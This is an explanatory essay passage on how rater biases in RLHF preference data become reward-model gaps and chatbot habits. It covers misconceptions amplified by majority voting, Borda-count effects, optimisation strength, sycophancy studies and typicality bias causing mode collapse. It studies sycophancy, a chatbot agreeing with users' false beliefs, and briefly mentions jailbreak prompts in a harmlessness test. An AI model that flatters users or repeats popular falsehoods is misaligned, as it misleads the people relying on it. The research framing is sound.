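Two large studies of science suggest that expertise doesn't remove the problem, although neither measures belief in particular claims. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 reviewers. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, which the researchers identified by keyword combinations that were new to the literature.

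Because reviewers were assigned at random, harsher reviewers can't explain why novel proposals scored lower. The novel proposals may still have been worse, since novelty itself wasn't randomly assigned and a proposal has no answer key. Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own fields, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws, which complicates the idea that people favour what they know. Knowing a subject well seems to be different from agreeing with a claim about it, and a rater with relevant expertise might judge familiar answers more harshly than a layperson would.

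Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined research articles from 2001 across all scientific disciplines. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, giving more weight to unlikely combinations. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to end up among the most cited 1%. But they were less likely to be highly cited in their first few years, and they tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors.

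The delay suggests that scientists undervalued many of these papers at first. But the citations of novel papers also varied more, so a journal editor had some reason to hesitate over one, much as a rater has some reason to doubt a surprising claim. Citations measure how much other scientists used a paper, and people can cite a paper that is wrong. An unusual reference list also doesn't mean that a paper contradicted what its readers believed. Both studies therefore give some evidence that evaluators mark down novelty, but little evidence about whether evaluators prefer popular falsehoods to unpopular truths.

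### What rating work is like

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) notes that analysts can typically see the prompt, the answers and the label, often a timestamp, and sometimes an identifier for the rater. They usually can't see time on task, breaks or workload. None of these items shows whether the rater looked anything up. This is a serious gap, because a rater who can search for the claim that people use only ten percent of their brains may correct the mistake in a minute, while one who can't search has only memory and plausibility to go on.

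Instructions to raters vary from loose to detailed. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it "largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful. OpenAI supervised its InstructGPT raters more closely. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), its researchers wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and set a soft cut-off for applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Such screening can exclude careless raters, but it can't remove the researchers' own mistakes and could even favour raters who share them.

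Long answers make rating harder. In *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025), annotators compared pairs of answers and guessed which one a given famous person would prefer. Many said they felt lost when comparing long paragraphs. Their agreement averaged 0.4 to 0.6 on scales where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Guessing a famous person's preference is unusual, but most preference labelling involves the same difficulty of keeping two long answers in mind.

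Raters often disagree on more ordinary tasks too. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators who could choose either answer or a tie agreed on nearly 80% of 300 prompts, which is high for such work. But *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, warns that annotators who agree may all be mistaken. This problem gets worse when raters prefer answers that match their beliefs. If 90% of a group believes the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains, its members will agree with one another far more often than those of an evenly divided group, and their shared error will make the dataset look cleaner.

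Raters also sometimes disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had originally called one answer much better (73.9%) rather than slightly better (58.6%). With only 75 comparisons, the true overall figure could easily be 10 points higher or lower. Still, we would expect 68% from raters who had an 80% chance of choosing their favoured answer each time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Such raters have real preferences, but small influences could change individual choices.

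### When raters have no opinion

Some raters may have no preference to report. Survey researchers call an answer a *non-attitude* when the person has no real opinion but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. One PRISM annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 to the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help.

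When the same PRISM annotator rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points about 20% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of these conflicts in which the prompt, answer and chatbot were identical. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model at 87 and later at 54, possibly because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers chose them for their inconsistency. The scores are also for single answers, and people may find it easier to choose between two answers than to put a number on one.

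Answers from people without opinions would mostly cancel out in a large dataset if they were random, but they would bias it if something pushed them in one direction. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, so the inconsistency was not just noise. A rater with no opinion about which of two answers is correct might likewise choose the one that sounds familiar. Research on fluency makes this plausible, but Ghafouri and colleagues did not test it.

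Raters' mood and fatigue could also push labels in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained stress may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If stress affected 20% of labels and raised the chance of choosing such an answer by 15 percentage points in those labels, such answers would be chosen 3 points more often overall. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift.

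These figures are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence from preference raters. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, who look at violent and abusive material. The hypothesis also concerns emotional support, so it is more relevant to sycophancy than to consensus bias. A tired rater may well check fewer facts and rely more on familiarity, but testing that would need a separate experiment.

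### From single sentences to long answers

The laboratory effects would probably shrink in real labelling. Participants in most illusory truth experiments judge one sentence at a time and have little besides how it feels to judge it by. A rater comparing two chatbot answers also notices their length, tone, organisation and usefulness, any of which could outweigh one familiar claim.

A rough calculation shows how much the other claims in an answer would dilute the effect of familiarity. Suppose raters' impressions of a claim follow a bell curve and familiarity raises the average by 0.37 standard deviations. If two answers each made one claim and differed only in familiarity, raters would choose the familiar one about 60% of the time. If each answer made ten independent claims of equal weight, and only one pair differed in familiarity, the figure would fall to about 53%. Detecting a preference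 that small would take about 1,800 independent comparisons. Even 60% is probably too high, because laboratory effect sizes usually come from averages over many statements, which vary less than single judgments.

There are also reasons to expect a larger effect. A myth that a rater has heard dozens of times outside the laboratory may have a bigger advantage than a sentence they read twice in an experiment, although multiplying the laboratory figure by the number of repetitions wouldn't give a reliable estimate. An answer can also depend on a single claim. If the question is how much of the brain people use, the ten-percent figure is most of the answer, and good organisation elsewhere will do little to reduce its influence on the rating. Familiar claims may also come in groups, since an answer that takes the conventional view of a subject tends to do so throughout.

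Longer answers could weaken or strengthen raters' preference for what they already believe. A longer answer has room to support an unfamiliar claim with evidence and explanation, which most laboratory statements lack. But raters who feel lost in long paragraphs may skim the evidence and rely on what sounds right. A correction may also have to repeat the myth to reject it, so both answers can contain the familiar sentence, and a rater who skims may not notice which one endorses it.

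Self-agreement needs the least extrapolation of the mechanisms discussed here, because it requires only that raters try to choose correct answers and sometimes hold false beliefs, as the survey of teachers suggests many would. The contribution of fluency is less certain. An experimenter could measure it by showing raters obscure claims in unrelated reading a week before labelling, with different claims for different raters, and then having everyone compare the same long answers. If raters who had read a claim chose answers containing it more often than raters who had not, the difference would be the effect of familiarity on real preference labels.

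## How does a rater tendency become a reward and then a model's habit?

When many raters share a false belief, optimisation can make a chatbot repeat it far more often than the raters chose it.

Suppose many raters compare two answers to the question "What is the largest desert on Earth?" One answer names the Sahara and the other, correctly, names Antarctica. In this invented example, 70% of the raters believe the largest desert is the Sahara, and they choose that answer 80% of the time. The other 30% know the correct answer but still choose the Sahara answer 10% of the time, through carelessness or because they like its wording. The Sahara answer then wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59% of the comparisons.

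The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted chance of each choice matches how often raters make it. A reward model that fits these labels will therefore score the Sahara answer higher by log(0.59 / 0.41), or 0.36 points.

### Why more labels don't correct the mistake

Antarctica would win a majority by luck about 3% of the time with 100 labels, and almost never with 1,000. More labels from the same kind of rater only bring the estimated gap closer to 0.36, because the error comes from the raters' beliefs, not the sample size.

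Better-informed raters would help. In this example, the two answers would tie if about 57% of raters held the misconception. The correct answer can therefore win even when most raters are mistaken, because raters who know the answer choose it more consistently than mistaken raters choose the Sahara.

Real datasets rarely have 1,000 labels for one pair of answers. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond the Binary* that a single annotator usually judges each pair. The loss on one label keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, so a reward model can learn a preference rate such as 59% only from many similar pairs. Padmakumar and colleagues asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, then compared these estimates with the predictions of a widely downloaded reward model. The correlation was 0.80 for 44 pairs where the prompt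 had a single correct answer, and 0.57 for 106 pairs where it had several. The sample is small and the annotators were guessing about other people, but the scores seem to have followed popular preference fairly closely on questions with one correct answer. A model that does this may reward a wrong answer when most people prefer it.

### What majority votes do to the gap

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as standard practice. Taking the majority removes some careless errors, but it exaggerates errors that most raters share.

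If each label is the majority vote of five raters, the Sahara answer wins whenever at least three of them choose it. The chance of that is

10 × 0.59³ × 0.41² + 5 × 0.59⁴ × 0.41 + 0.59⁵ ≈ 67%

The reward gap rises from 0.36 to about 0.69. With 25 raters per label, the Sahara answer would win about 82% of the time and the gap would be about 1.5. Majority voting also strengthens a preference for the correct answer when most raters already favor it. If individual raters chose the Sahara answer 41% of the time, majorities of five would choose it only 33% of the time.

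Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on two datasets with several annotators per pair, once with majority labels and once with every annotator's label. They then compared the models on pairs where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice. On MultiPref, the reward models gave their preferred answer an average win probability of 0.79 with majority labels and 0.67 with all labels. On HelpSteer2, the averages were 0.75 and 0.72. Majority labels gave the higher probability on both datasets, as the arithmetic predicts.

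Annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, yet with both kinds of training, the reward models left gaps between the two responses' scores much like those for pairs the annotators agreed on. Most of the disagreements had little to do with facts. In samples the researchers examined by hand, length was a cause of 38% of disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors and invented content were a cause of 14% and 24%. The study therefore shows that majority labels can widen score gaps in general, but it doesn't measure how much they strengthen popular misconceptions.

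Developers with several labels per pair can avoid the extra exaggeration by keeping the split. *Soft labels* record the share of annotators who chose each answer, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds them from four public datasets, two of which are versions of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. If s is the share who chose the Sahara answer and d is its lead in reward, the loss becomes

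−s · log σ(d) − (1 − s) · log σ(−d)

which is lowest when σ(d) = s. A soft label of 59% brings the gap back to 0.36. It preserves the raters' mistake at its original size.

### One score for raters who disagree

The reward gap of 0.36 in favour of the Sahara matches neither group of raters. Raters who believe the answer is the Sahara would alone produce a gap of 1.4 in its favour, and those who know better would produce a gap of 2.2 against it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' choices but is not given to the reward model, such as who the rater is or what they believe.

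Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training with hidden context ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average chance that an answer beats another answer. Ranking this way is equivalent to a well-known voting rule. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers compared equally often, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

When there are only two answers, the one with the higher Borda count is the one most raters choose. A third answer can change the result. Suppose raters are comparing answers to the question of which desert is the largest, and some comparisons include the Gobi. Raters who believe the answer is the Sahara may prefer the Gobi to Antarctica because an ice sheet seems less plausible to them, while raters who know the answer is Antarctica may prefer the Sahara to the Gobi because they think it is closer to the truth.

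| Choice | Raters who believe in the Sahara | Raters who know better | All raters, if 70% believe in the Sahara | All raters, if 55% do |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sahara over Antarctica | 80% | 10% | 59% | 48.5% |
| Sahara over the Gobi | 90% | 70% | 84% | 81% |
| Antarctica over the Gobi | 30% | 90% | 48% | 57% |

If 70% of raters believe the answer is the Sahara, the Sahara's Borda count is 71.5% and Antarctica's is 44.5%. Fitting one set of scores to all three comparisons puts the Sahara 0.77 ahead of Antarctica. That is more than double the gap without the Gobi, although no rater has changed their mind about the Sahara and Antarctica.

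The case where 55% believe the Sahara answer is more troubling. The reward model scores this popular falsehood above the truth, Antarctica, even though a narrow majority of raters chose Antarctica over the Sahara. Antarctica also beats the Gobi, but the Sahara beats the Gobi so heavily that its Borda count is 65%, against 54% for Antarctica, and its reward is 0.30 higher.

This is an example of a known weakness of the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda can fail to pick an option that beats every other option head to head. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Borda favours compromise answers that no group strongly objects to and ranks divisive answers lower. An unfamiliar truth could easily be divisive, because people who know it prefer it to every other answer and people who don't may find it absurd.

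It is unknown how often this happens in practice. Developers do not compare every possible pair of answers equally often, and raters will rarely judge the Gobi if the language model rarely proposes it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also reports the objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot has vastly more possible answers, which are related to one another.

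Preference labels also don't record how much each choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-advice chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information is a slight nuisance to the majority and very valuable to the minority, but each person's choice counts equally. They prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot always show which answer has the higher average value. For the same reason, an expert who is certain of an answer has no more influence on the reward than a rater who is guessing.

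The ranking would match average value if raters' differences were the same kind of random noise on every answer. A shared misconception violates this condition because it consistently favours one answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a real case of hidden context, the HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They measured how often a reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful reply higher 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both. The experiment shows that a single score can end up as a compromise between conflicting groups of labels, although the conflict here was between two criteria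 rather than two beliefs.

### From a small gap to a habit

Suppose the chatbot starts by naming the Sahara and Antarctica equally often, and its developers optimise it against the original gap of 0.36. The best policy multiplies the odds of the Sahara answer by exp(0.36 / β), which equals the raters' own odds raised to the power 1/β:

(0.59 / 0.41)^(1/β)

With β at 1, the chatbot would name the Sahara 59% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. Lowering β to 0.2 raises the odds of that answer to the fifth power, or about 6 to 1, and the share of correct answers falls from 50% before training to about 14%. If the labels are instead majority votes of five raters, with β still at 0.2, the odds are about 31 to 1 and the correct share is about 3%.

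Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that this exaggeration can occur even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly. In their simplest example, 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy always gives the first answer. They call this extreme outcome *preference collapse*, and want chatbots to match the split in people's preferences instead. Matching the split is reasonable for a question about what to drink, but not when the split comes from a misconception.

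### The general result

Shapira and colleagues work out when optimisation makes a behaviour more common. They apply their results to sycophancy, but much of the mathematics covers any behaviour that an answer can show. Let g be 1 for answers that show it and 0 for the rest. With β as the KL coefficient, each answer has the weight w = exp(r / β), and Z is the average weight of the starting model's answers. Then

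change in the share of answers showing the behaviour = Cov(g, w) / Z

where Cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. In plain words, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when answers that show it have a higher average weight than answers that don't. In the desert example, Sahara answers have a weight of 6.17 if we set the weight of Antarctica answers to 1. The covariance is 1.29 and Z is 3.59, so the Sahara's share rises by 36 percentage points, from 50% to 86%.

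When optimisation is weak, the formula reduces to a condition on average rewards. If p is the share of the starting model's answers that show the behaviour, then for a large β

change ≈ p(1 − p) × reward gap / β

so the behaviour spreads if answers that show it have the higher average reward. This is the *mean-gap condition*. With a gap of 0.36 and β at 5, the Sahara's share rises by only about 1.8 points.

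The next step is to trace the gap back to the raters. For a prompt that conveys a false belief, Shapira and colleagues take pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer in such a pair, the *mixed-pair bias statistic* is

B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

B equals the reward gap if some set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce all the raters' probabilities exactly. In the two-answer example, replacing "agreeing" with "naming the Sahara" gives B = 0.36.

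Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule. For each answer, let U be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. Then

change = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Best-of-16 depends only on the order of the scores, so how much the two groups overlap matters more than the size of the gap between them. If every Sahara answer scored slightly above every Antarctica answer, best-of-16 would select a Sahara answer more than 99.99% of the time. If the scores within each group instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same average gap of 0.36 would raise the Sahara's share from 50% to only about 66%.

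### Why confidence protects a policy

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model is undecided and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that stays confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user says, should hardly be affected. The reward can't amplify a wrong answer that the model never produces.

The protection is weaker when optimisation is strong. The desert example with β at 0.2 gives these results:

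| Sahara answers before training | After training on individual labels | After training on majority labels |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 86% | 97% |
| 10% | 41% | 77% |
| 1% | 6% | 24% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% |

Individual labels change a chatbot that starts out 99.9% correct very little, but majority labels could make one that starts out 99% correct wrong about a quarter of the time. A given reward gap multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by the same factor wherever the chatbot starts, so when the gap is large or β is small, the chatbot has to start out very confident in the correct answer to change little.

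### When a majority preference leaves no gap

Raters can prefer agreeing answers most of the time without giving them a higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, because the difference in average reward depends on the average log-odds of winning, not the average win rate. A few large losses can therefore outweigh many narrow wins.

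Suppose nine out of ten Sahara answers are well written and beat Antarctica answers 65.5% of the time. The other tenth are gibberish and win 0.1% of the time. Sahara answers still win 59% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is lower than that of Antarctica answers (B = −0.11).

The chatbot would still repeat the misconception despite this negative gap. With β at 0.2, the best policy drops the gibberish and gives a well-written Sahara answer about 96% of the time. The mean-gap condition predicts the right direction only when β is above about 20, where optimisation is extremely weak. High-scoring answers matter more as β falls, so a group's average reward becomes a poor predictor of the policy's behaviour.

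Sensitivity to high scores can also favor true answers. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which answers that agree with the user all score 1, and answers that correct the user score 0 apart from a few that score much higher. If one in 100 corrections scored 5, the share of agreeing answers would rise from 50% to 52% with β at 1. With β at 0.2, the chatbot would give one of the high-scoring corrections almost every time. Such corrections exist only if raters reward a very good explanation of an unfamiliar truth and the language model can write one.

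The gap can also be lost when no set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with two agreeing answers and two corrections. One agreeing answer beats the first correction 98% of the time, the first correction beats the second 94% of the time, and the second correction beats that same agreeing answer 64% of the time. The four answers together have a B of 0.32, but the fitted gap is −0.07.

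Shapira and colleagues prove that a large enough B guarantees a gap in the expected direction. The required size depends on the average error in the fitted probabilities. A B of 0.36 is enough if the probabilities for the mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is below about 3 percentage points. The error can easily be larger when raters hold conflicting beliefs, since no single set of scores fits even the three desert comparisons well.

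The reward model's form can cause similar failures. A linear reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer, with the same weights for every answer. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes proofs that an optimally trained linear reward can contradict a majority preference among raters, or even a unanimous one. Real reward models are much more flexible, but their scores for different answers still depend on shared parameters.

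### What public reward models do

These results show what a reward gap would do, but not how often real reward models have one. To find out, Shapira and colleagues built prompts from questions in sources including TruthfulQA and TriviaQA. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others they challenge the chatbot's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user's view and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each trained on human comparisons, scored all 128 answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. The share was slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts and similar for all three reward models, regardless of size.

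On most prompts, these reward models therefore favoured correction over agreement, so optimisation should make a chatbot more willing to correct the user on a typical prompt. The minority of prompts where they favoured agreement is still large enough to matter.

The percentage counts small and large gaps equally, and a prompt with no real gap could fall on either side by chance. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, and the researchers acknowledge that reward models might have responded to an encouraging or assertive style as well as to agreement. They did not control for length or sentiment strength. Some questions also had no ordinary factual answer, such as "What is your favorite color?", where the user suggested blue.

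The researchers next tested whether the tilt predicted behaviour. They drew answers from a different language model and used best-of-N to select among them. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts that tilted towards agreement and less sycophantic on prompts that tilted towards correction. Some relationship was almost bound to appear, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. The more informative finding is that a tilt measured on answers written for that purpose also predicted the direction of change in another model's ordinary answers.

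Shapira and colleagues also compared a public model trained with reinforcement learning to the version it started from. The trained model was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. This result is consistent with their account, but it doesn't show that the gaps they measured caused the change.

### From agreement with the user to agreement with common belief

The optimisation results apply unchanged to consensus bias. We can let g mark answers that assert a popular falsehood when the user has stated no view, and calculate B from pairs that compare the falsehood with the truth. If the falsehood has the higher average reward, weak optimisation will make it more common. Stronger optimisation will do the same if the falsehood has the higher average weight.

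Only some of the reasons for raters' choices still apply when the user has stated no view. A rater can still choose the Sahara answer because it agrees with the rater's own view, but not to spare the user's feelings.

Confidence may also offer less protection against common falsehoods. A starting model that knows the answer could still yield to a user who suggests a different one. A neutral prompt removes that pressure, but the model may have learned from text that repeats the misconception, and so be unsure about the same questions that raters get wrong. In that case p(1 − p) would be large where the labels are least reliable. The experiment did not test this.

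The user took a position or raised a challenge in all of these prompts, so the finding that 30–40% of them tilted towards agreement is not an estimate of consensus bias. The results faintly suggest that an answer's popularity does not have a large effect of its own. TruthfulQA's questions target popular misconceptions, while wrong answers to trivia questions are usually not popular, yet the rates of tilt were similar across the benchmarks. But the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and subject matter, so a direct test would be to remove the user's suggestion from each prompt and score the same answers again.

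## Do labels and reward models favour familiar wording?

People seem to give higher ratings to text that a base model assigns high probability, even when they consider the answers equally correct. It is less certain that reward models and model judges learn the same preference.

The main evidence about human raters comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose paper *Verbalized Sampling* introduced the term "typicality bias". They took 6,874 pairs of answers from the training data of HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. They measured each answer's typicality as its average log-likelihood per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5.

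As a formula, their model of the reward is

r(x, y) = true usefulness + α · log π₀(y | x) + noise

where π₀ is the base model. The researchers estimated α from which answer in each pair had the higher helpfulness rating, and got 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, roughly eight and nine standard errors above zero. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival would win about 59% of the time instead of 50%.

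They also fitted all 28,283 pairs, adjusting for any difference in correctness ratings. The estimates of α fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49. But a difference of one standard deviation in typicality now multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.8, instead of 1.4 or 1.5, because answers in the full set differ about twice as much in typicality.

A further check used 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. Five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. The paper describes these results as 4 to 12 points above chance, but the lowest is only 1.6 points above it, within the margin of error. Agreement was weakest for human judgments of summaries. This check is less informative than the HelpSteer test because the two answers in each pair were not matched for correctness, so base models may give good answers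 higher probabilities and raters may simply prefer good answers.

### From a mild taste to the same joke every time

Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain *mode collapse*, the tendency of trained chatbots to give one answer, or a few similar ones, when many different answers would be acceptable. In their illustration, a chatbot gets five requests for a joke about coffee and replies each time, "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!"

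Their explanation puts this reward into the formula for the best policy, π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). The noise term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels. Since exp(α · log π₀ / β) is the same as π₀ raised to the power α/β, the best policy becomes proportional to

π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(true usefulness / β)

Among equally useful answers, the second factor is constant, so the policy's probabilities are the starting probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β and rescaled to add up to 1. Any positive α makes the most likely answers even more likely, and a smaller β strengthens the effect.

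Suppose α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, which gives an exponent of 3. If the starting model gives two equally good answers 60% and 40% of the time, cubing those probabilities gives 0.216 and 0.064. Rescaled to sum to 1, they become 77% and 23%, which is how often the policy gives each answer. The effect is stronger when the most likely answer has many alternatives. If the model starts with one coffee joke at 20% and eighty others at 1% each, the first joke rises to 99%.

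The derivation treats the base model and the starting model as the same. In practice, the starting model is usually the base model after fine-tuning on example answers, so the two differ. The reward would still favour text that is likely under the base model, but the resulting probabilities would no longer be a simple power of the starting ones.

### Per token or per answer?

The estimate of 0.57 doesn't belong in that exponent because it measures the effect of average log-likelihood *per token*, whereas the derivation uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer, summed over its tokens.

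Suppose each token lowers an answer's log-likelihood by 1 on average. If an α of 0.57 applied to whole answers, a 200-token answer would score 57 points below a 100-token answer just for being longer, and raters would almost never choose it.

For answers of 100 tokens, a per-token α of 0.57 corresponds to a whole-answer α of 0.0057. With β at 0.2, this gives an exponent of about 1.03, which hardly changes a split of 60% to 40%. Using the per-token value directly in the formula would give an exponent of 3.85.

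The bias could still have a large effect on which *kinds* of answer a chatbot gives. Suppose the starting model writes conventional and unusual stories equally often, and they are equally good, but the conventional ones are more typical by one standard deviation of the differences in the matched HelpSteer pairs. Under the Llama estimate, the conventional stories would then get about 0.35 more reward. With β at 0.2, the best policy would write a conventional story about 85% of the time. The HelpSteer result therefore supports a drift towards conventional text, but not the claim that a chatbot will repeat one long answer word for word.

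### What else does likelihood measure?

Part of the HelpSteer effect may come from qualities that raters are right to reward. Helpfulness covers more than correctness, and clear, complete and relevant answers may also be more predictable than muddled ones. The regressions don't control for clarity or length.

Equal correctness ratings also control only roughly for correctness, because two answers can share a rating even if one contains a worse mistake. The 6,874 tied pairs make up about a quarter of the full set, which suggests a coarse scale, since exact ties would be rare on a fine one. If the more accurate answer in a tied pair is usually also the more predictable one, the regression attributes some of its advantage to typicality.

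Length may also affect the estimate. The first few tokens of a text are usually the hardest to predict, so they raise the average unpredictability of a short text more than that of a long one. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, report that a story consisting only of the word "Silence" looked extremely unpredictable until they put the writing prompt in front of it. Including the prompt reduces this problem but may not remove it. If raters also find longer answers more helpful, some of α could reflect a preference for length.

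Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to separate predictability from quality, and found it hard. They had Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, write pairs of stories meant to differ only in predictability. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, produced the less predictable story in 19 of 20 pairs, but it also damaged the stories. In one, a character says that a river hasn't existed for centuries and then asks why it is missing from a map.

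The two researchers scored eight pairs of stories without knowing which story was which. Four pairs came from the temperature method, and the other four matched ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. The researchers preferred the more predictable story in six pairs. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or below out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones. The sample was tiny and deliberately included some extreme pairs, but the results show how a rater could favour typical text because it makes more sense. A better test would use two wordings of the same claim that independent readers had judged equally clear.

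### A tie-breaker between equally correct answers

The HelpSteer result shows only what may influence the choice between answers that raters judged equally correct. Matching on correctness removes the pairs that would be most useful for studying consensus bias. A rater who believes that the Sahara is the largest desert on Earth will probably rate that answer as more correct than "Antarctica", so the two answers won't form a matched pair. In the larger regression, the adjustment for correctness would hide the rater's mistake by treating it as a real difference in correctness.

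The estimated bias would also be small for two sentences that differ only in the name of the desert. Suppose a base model gives "Sahara" three times the probability of "Antarctica", and both sentences have ten tokens with otherwise equal probabilities. Their average log-likelihoods differ by 0.11, which adds about 0.06 points to the Sahara sentence's reward at an α of 0.57. If nothing else distinguished them, raters would choose Antarctica 48% of the time, so even a slight preference for the truth would outweigh the bias.

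For one-word answers, the same calculation gives the Sahara an advantage of 0.63 points, ten times as much, though the HelpSteer estimate may not apply to answers that short. In either case, if raters strongly preferred the Sahara, the reason would more likely be their beliefs about deserts than the wording.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy for mode collapse, called *verbalized sampling*, that needs no new training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of a single joke. A chatbot may keep giving the same joke when asked for one, but its most likely list of five should contain different jokes.

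In experiments on creative writing, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests, without a consistent loss of quality. The diversity score measures how much the answers differ in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Direct request | Request for a list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
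| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Much of the gain comes from asking for a list. For jokes, asking for a plain list accounts for 89% of the improvement, and asking for probabilities adds the rest. Human raters also saw little difference between the two methods for jokes, but a clearer difference for poems and stories.

Outside results are mixed. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* had more success with a method that writes a story with blanks for the characters' names and uses verbalized sampling to propose names. This method cut the chance that two characters shared a name by 89% on average, without the further step the researchers later added to penalise overused names.

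Asking for an improbable answer may not produce one. Nik Khah and Bahreini told Zephyr, a small chatbot, to write a story that it would give a probability under 10%, but the stories were no less predictable than usual. The researchers suggest that Zephyr turned to melodrama, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms. Zephyr wrote only one story at a time, and Zhang and colleagues report that larger models benefit more from their method.

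The success of verbalized sampling is also weak evidence that typicality bias caused the mode collapse. The method should help whenever a chatbot can still produce varied answers but tends to give the same one when asked for a single answer, whatever caused that tendency.

### Where does the variety disappear?

If typicality bias in preference labels were the main cause of mode collapse, models should lose most of their variety when developers train them on those labels. Researchers disagree about whether this stage reduces variety more than the earlier supervised fine-tuning stage, in which a model imitates example answers.

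*The Alignment Tax* (2026) blames preference training for making answers less varied. It compares Zephyr's base model with the versions after fine-tuning and then DPO, using ten answers from each to 200 questions. All ten answers fell into a single group of similar answers on 0% of questions for the base model, 1.5% after fine-tuning and 4% after DPO, and the last rise amounts to five questions. But the average number of groups per question fell by about the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 after fine-tuning and then to 8.01 after DPO.

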